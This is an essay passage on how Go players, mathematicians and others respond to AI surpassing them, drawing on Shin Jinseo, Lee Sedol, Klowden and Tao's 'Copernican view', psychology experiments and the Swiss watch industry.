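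*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) examines whole positions in professional games from 1980 to 2026. It uses KataGo to estimate who will end up owning each point on the board, and how far the outcome in one place depends on the outcome elsewhere. It collects these dependencies in a matrix and takes the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, as a measure of "strategic tension". A board with only two regions shows the idea. If c is the correlation between the outcomes in the two regions, then:

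λ₁ = 1 + |c|

Two unrelated fights give a tension of 1, while two fights with a correlation of 0.8 give a tension of 1.8. In the second case, a player can't deal with the fights one at a time, because each move affects both.

Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained positions with more tension, closer to those in the programs' own games. In Go, tension generally falls as players improve, because beginners get into messy local fights that raise it, so the resemblance to the programs' games is better evidence of skill than the rise in tension alone. It suggests that professionals have learned to handle a kind of complexity they used to avoid, which would be hard to do by memorizing openings. It also means that they play more like machines, which people who loved the variety of human styles may not consider a gain. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that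 professionals now reproduce AI moves rather than develop their own style, and that this has started a debate about creativity.

### What Go players said ten years later

Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, spends more than ten hours a day with AI, according to 羊城晚报. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) mentions a 2022 study in which his moves matched the AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% among all players. Shin describes his preparation for matches as "almost like an ascetic practice" and says he constantly thinks about why the AI chose a move. He also says his game has changed a lot because he has to follow the AI's directions to some extent.

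Lee Sedol now teaches at a university in Ulsan. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave him a plaque to mark the anniversary of his match with AlphaGo (Nam (2026), in *Marking 10th anniv. of legendary AI-human Go match*). In September, Lee compared the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo to that between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown that people's abilities rise quickly as they come to understand AI and learn from it (장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*).

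Two years earlier he had sounded much sadder. In an interview in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he described his defeat by AlphaGo as, in a sense, the collapse of his "entire world". He thought AI had changed the nature of the game, and that people no longer felt the awe they once had for creative play. He may have cheered up since, but the two sets of remarks are compatible. Humans can play better Go than ever while a great player no longer gets what he wanted from the game, and measuring the quality of moves would not reveal that loss.

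In July 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo, starting each with two stones on the board. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, puts that advantage at about 18.5 points. KataGo surprised Shin on the third move of the first game, and he lost. He told reporters that everything he had prepared had come to nothing in two moves, and apologized for losing so easily. He then won the second game, and won the third by 11.5 points, giving up only about seven points of his head start.

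Morse calls that margin "absolutely absurd", since another strong program, FineArt, beats professionals in about 90% of casual games with the same handicap. But the match doesn't show that humans are catching up. Shin Jinseo had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. The organizers also did not turn on a setting that makes KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. They plan to hold a match every year and make KataGo gradually stronger.

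羊城晚报 describes the Go contest as a humble challenge from a student to a teacher, meant to find out how well a human with a head start can do against a machine. Two rich Korean Go fans helped set it up, and Lantz found it very exciting. People can evidently care how well a human plays without believing that a human might be the best player in the world.

Morse thinks AI has mostly been good for Go. He can test a theory by using KataGo to evaluate a move, whereas he would once have had to go to Asia to find enough strong players to ask. Fanatical Futurist reports that more women are rising through the professional ranks. This may be because anyone with a computer can now get good teaching.

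Morse complains that cheating with AI is very common online, and that weaker players have begun to treat the program as an "answer sheet" and get frustrated when they can't find the right move. When he was learning, he would review a game, guess what had gone wrong and try something else next time, which made playing feel more like exploring. Amateurs who look up the answer first miss that. The program doesn't have to be better than every human to have this effect, because a book of answers by a human champion could have done much the same.

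### Mathematicians after the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have had much less time to adjust than chess and Go players. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao still thought deep conjectures were beyond any AI working entirely on its own. The Navier-Stokes and Riemann proofs came later that year. It is far too early to say whether fewer students will choose mathematics or more professors will retire.

They began by checking that the Riemann proof was valid and that it proved the right theorem. The second of these checks may sound unnecessary, but Klowden and Tao had warned that a computer can prove a slightly different statement from the one people meant. Fermat's last theorem says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy

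aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is greater than 2. It assumes that natural numbers start at 1. A program that also allowed zero could point out that 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and so produce a formally correct proof that the theorem is false. Anyone would notice the mistake in this example, but in more advanced mathematics it could lie in a definition that few people ever read. Such checking gives people something useful to do, though some of it already consists of running other programs.

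Mathematicians then tried to understand the proof, but they have not yet succeeded. Klowden and Tao had expected this problem too. They say experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", an impression they form before checking the details. A proof smells right if it shows which steps are essential and why the result should be true. An AI trained only to be correct might produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every test but teach people surprisingly little, and the Riemann proof fits that description for now.

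Some mathematicians are also still reviewing the draft proof that Masullo wrote without AI, although they have known since November that the hypothesis is true. They therefore have other reasons to read it. Curiosity is one, but credit and perhaps prize money also depend on the outcome of the review.

In an essay published the day before the Riemann proof, Kempes and Krakauer argue that scientists would have plenty to do even if machines solved every practical problem. They imagine aliens landing on Earth who already know everything scientists hope to discover. People would have to learn to communicate with the aliens and then work through what they know, which might take generations. Some of that knowledge might not overlap with ours at all, and people would need to debate what the differences meant. The amount of interesting work might even grow. Kempes and Krakauer think this seems surprising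 only to people who believe science exists to produce useful solutions. They think its purpose is understanding, which people don't get just by having a solution.

The search for ideas in the Riemann proof is a small example of such work. But learning what somebody else already knows is closer to being a student than a discoverer, and Lederman, for one, would miss making discoveries. The argument also depends on the aliens being hard to understand. If they were excellent teachers, people might learn what they wanted to know quickly, which would improve their understanding but leave too little work for a career.

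Mathematicians need theorems to build their reputations as well as to understand mathematics. Klowden and Tao mention a comparison between reputation and money, in which mathematicians earn credibility by proving difficult results and spend it on speculative work, such as proposing conjectures. If a machine can prove the difficult results, a young mathematician has no obvious way to start building credibility. Chess avoids this problem by banning engines from tournaments, so a win still shows how good the player is. A university could give its students exams without AI, but a journal can't easily tell who found a proof, and it has little reason to reject a correct theorem because a machine helped.

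Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians' work to change. Computers may take over more of the proving, while people concentrate on what is harder to check automatically, such as why a question is worth asking or why a method should work. Some might specialize in directing AI assistants, and others in interpreting the results. Mathematicians have adapted to computers before. Many objected at first to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, but they eventually agreed on standards for such proofs, like publishing code that others can run. Klowden and Tao also fear that there will be many papers that are correct and new but add no understanding, so deciding what deserves attention may become a larger part of the job.

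### The Copernican view

Klowden and Tao also ask how people should think about their own minds if AI comes to match or exceed experts in every practical respect. They consider three answers and reject all of them:

- **Retreat into technique.** A mathematician could treat the subject as manipulating symbols according to rules, in which case it makes no difference whether a human or a machine does it. But this offers no help in deciding which problems to study or how to inspire students.
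- **Claim a special status for human thought.** One could insist that machines will always lack true understanding, however well they perform. Klowden and Tao think people who say this will have to rely on an ever shorter list of things that AI can't do.
- **Hand everything over.** Some enthusiasts expect AI to make human thinking obsolete and look forward to the free time. Klowden and Tao warn that people could then lose the ability to control or even understand the machines that run their civilization.

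Klowden and Tao prefer what they call a Copernican view. Astronomers once put the Earth at the center of the universe and later learned that it is one planet among countless others. People still care more about the Earth than about Neptune, which is reasonable, because they live here. Klowden and Tao think people have treated human intelligence as the center in the same way and are now discovering, or creating, other "planets" of intelligence. People don't need to deny that these exist or argue about which should be the new center. They can go on caring mainly about human thought, and might learn more about it by comparing it with another kind.

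This is a sensible reply to wounded pride, and it is less demanding than the two usual replies, which require people either to prove that humans are better or to pretend to be neutral between humans and machines. Bernard Williams's loyalty to humanity has a similar structure, though Klowden and Tao put more emphasis on curiosity about the newcomers. The reply also fits chess players, who accept that engines are stronger but remain much more interested in one another.

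Klowden and Tao's Copernican view answers a question about status, but it doesn't resolve questions about money and control. The comparison with planets fails where mathematicians have most to lose, because other planets don't compete for their jobs. A mathematician can accept that her mind is one among many kinds and still wonder who will pay her salary. She might also point out that astronomers found the other planets, whereas companies are building AI and can decide what it is for. Klowden and Tao take this seriously elsewhere in the paper, where they argue that AI should meet real human needs and benefit most people, and they compare today's AI companies with the railroad barons of the nineteenth century.

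### Experiments on being outdone

Chess lost its place as a test of intelligence soon after machines mastered it, and psychologists have found a similar response in experiments. Santoro and Monin (2023), in *The AI Effect*, found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. Cha and colleagues (2020) had earlier described such responses as compensation for lost distinctiveness. When humans compare badly with machines on one quality, people can turn to others on which humans still come out ahead. In more recent experiments by Xu and colleagues, which fit this pattern, people who saw robots as having more agency thought agency mattered less to being human.

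This supports Aaronson's suspicion that people redefine humanity to stay ahead of machines, but it doesn't show that they are fooling themselves. Once people learn that a program can play brilliant chess without feeling anything, they know that playing well doesn't require an inner life, and they may reasonably conclude that chess was never central to being human.

To help separate pride from reasonable learning, researchers could tell one group that AI has mastered humor and another that dolphins have. If people were protecting humans' distinctiveness, both groups should come to see humor as less essential. If they were learning what humor requires, the news about AI should change their views more, because it would suggest that something without feelings can be funny.

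These studies also measure opinions shortly after people read or hear something, and changing an answer on a questionnaire is much easier than giving up a hobby or a career. In chess, people changed their minds about what the game proves but kept playing it. So we can't infer from the experiments that people will stop reasoning, or stop enjoying it, once they no longer think of it as distinctively human.

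### How far the games are a guide

Chess and Go players choose a difficult way to do something nobody needs done, and audiences want to watch humans do it. Kempes and Krakauer compare this to the marathon, which a Bugatti Chiron could finish in about 12 minutes. The runners' achievement is no less impressive because a car is faster, and the same is true of Usain Bolt and a fighter jet.

Mathematics is partly like chess and Go. People solve problems for pleasure, and a beautiful argument can attract an audience. But governments and companies also pay for results, and if they only wanted the answer, they would be foolish to prefer a slower human to a faster machine. Chess and Go are good evidence that people won't lose interest in mathematics, but poor evidence that they will go on getting paid for it.

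Kempes and Krakauer offer a third example that is closer to ordinary work. In 1969 Seiko introduced the first quartz watch, which kept better time than any mechanical watch. Swiss watchmakers eventually recovered by selling increasingly ingenious mechanical watches. Some now contain a tourbillon, a device from 1795 that corrected for gravity in pocket watches and today only shows off the watchmaker's skill. Kempes and Krakauer treat this as a success, and it was one for the craft, but a market for admired human skill can survive while employing far fewer people. They also say the crisis decimated the industry, which is an understatement, since roughly two-thirds of its jobs disappeared.

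The evidence from games leaves out players who quit, just as accounts of how well watchmaking is doing leave out the watchmakers who lost their jobs. If 60 of 100 professionals rate their enjoyment of Go at 8 out of 10 and the other 40 rate it at 3, the average is 6. If those 40 quit, the average rises to 8, although nobody enjoys the game more than before. Interviews with current champions have the same bias. Shin Jinseo thrives on studying with AI, and a player who hated it would have been unlikely to reach the top.

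Lee was famous enough for reporters to ask him why he left, which is unusual for players who quit. Researchers could find out how typical he is by tracing the professionals and club members of 2015 who no longer play. Many will have stopped because of age, children or work. Researchers could count how many mention machines, and ask whether those players had cared more than others about being the best.

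Even that study would leave out people who never started. Morse took up Go after AlphaGo had beaten Lee, so the defeat didn't put him off, but it may have put off others, and no club would have a record of them. Universities could do better with mathematics if they begin now, by asking this year's students whether they plan to become mathematicians and why, then asking them again in five years, including those who have left.
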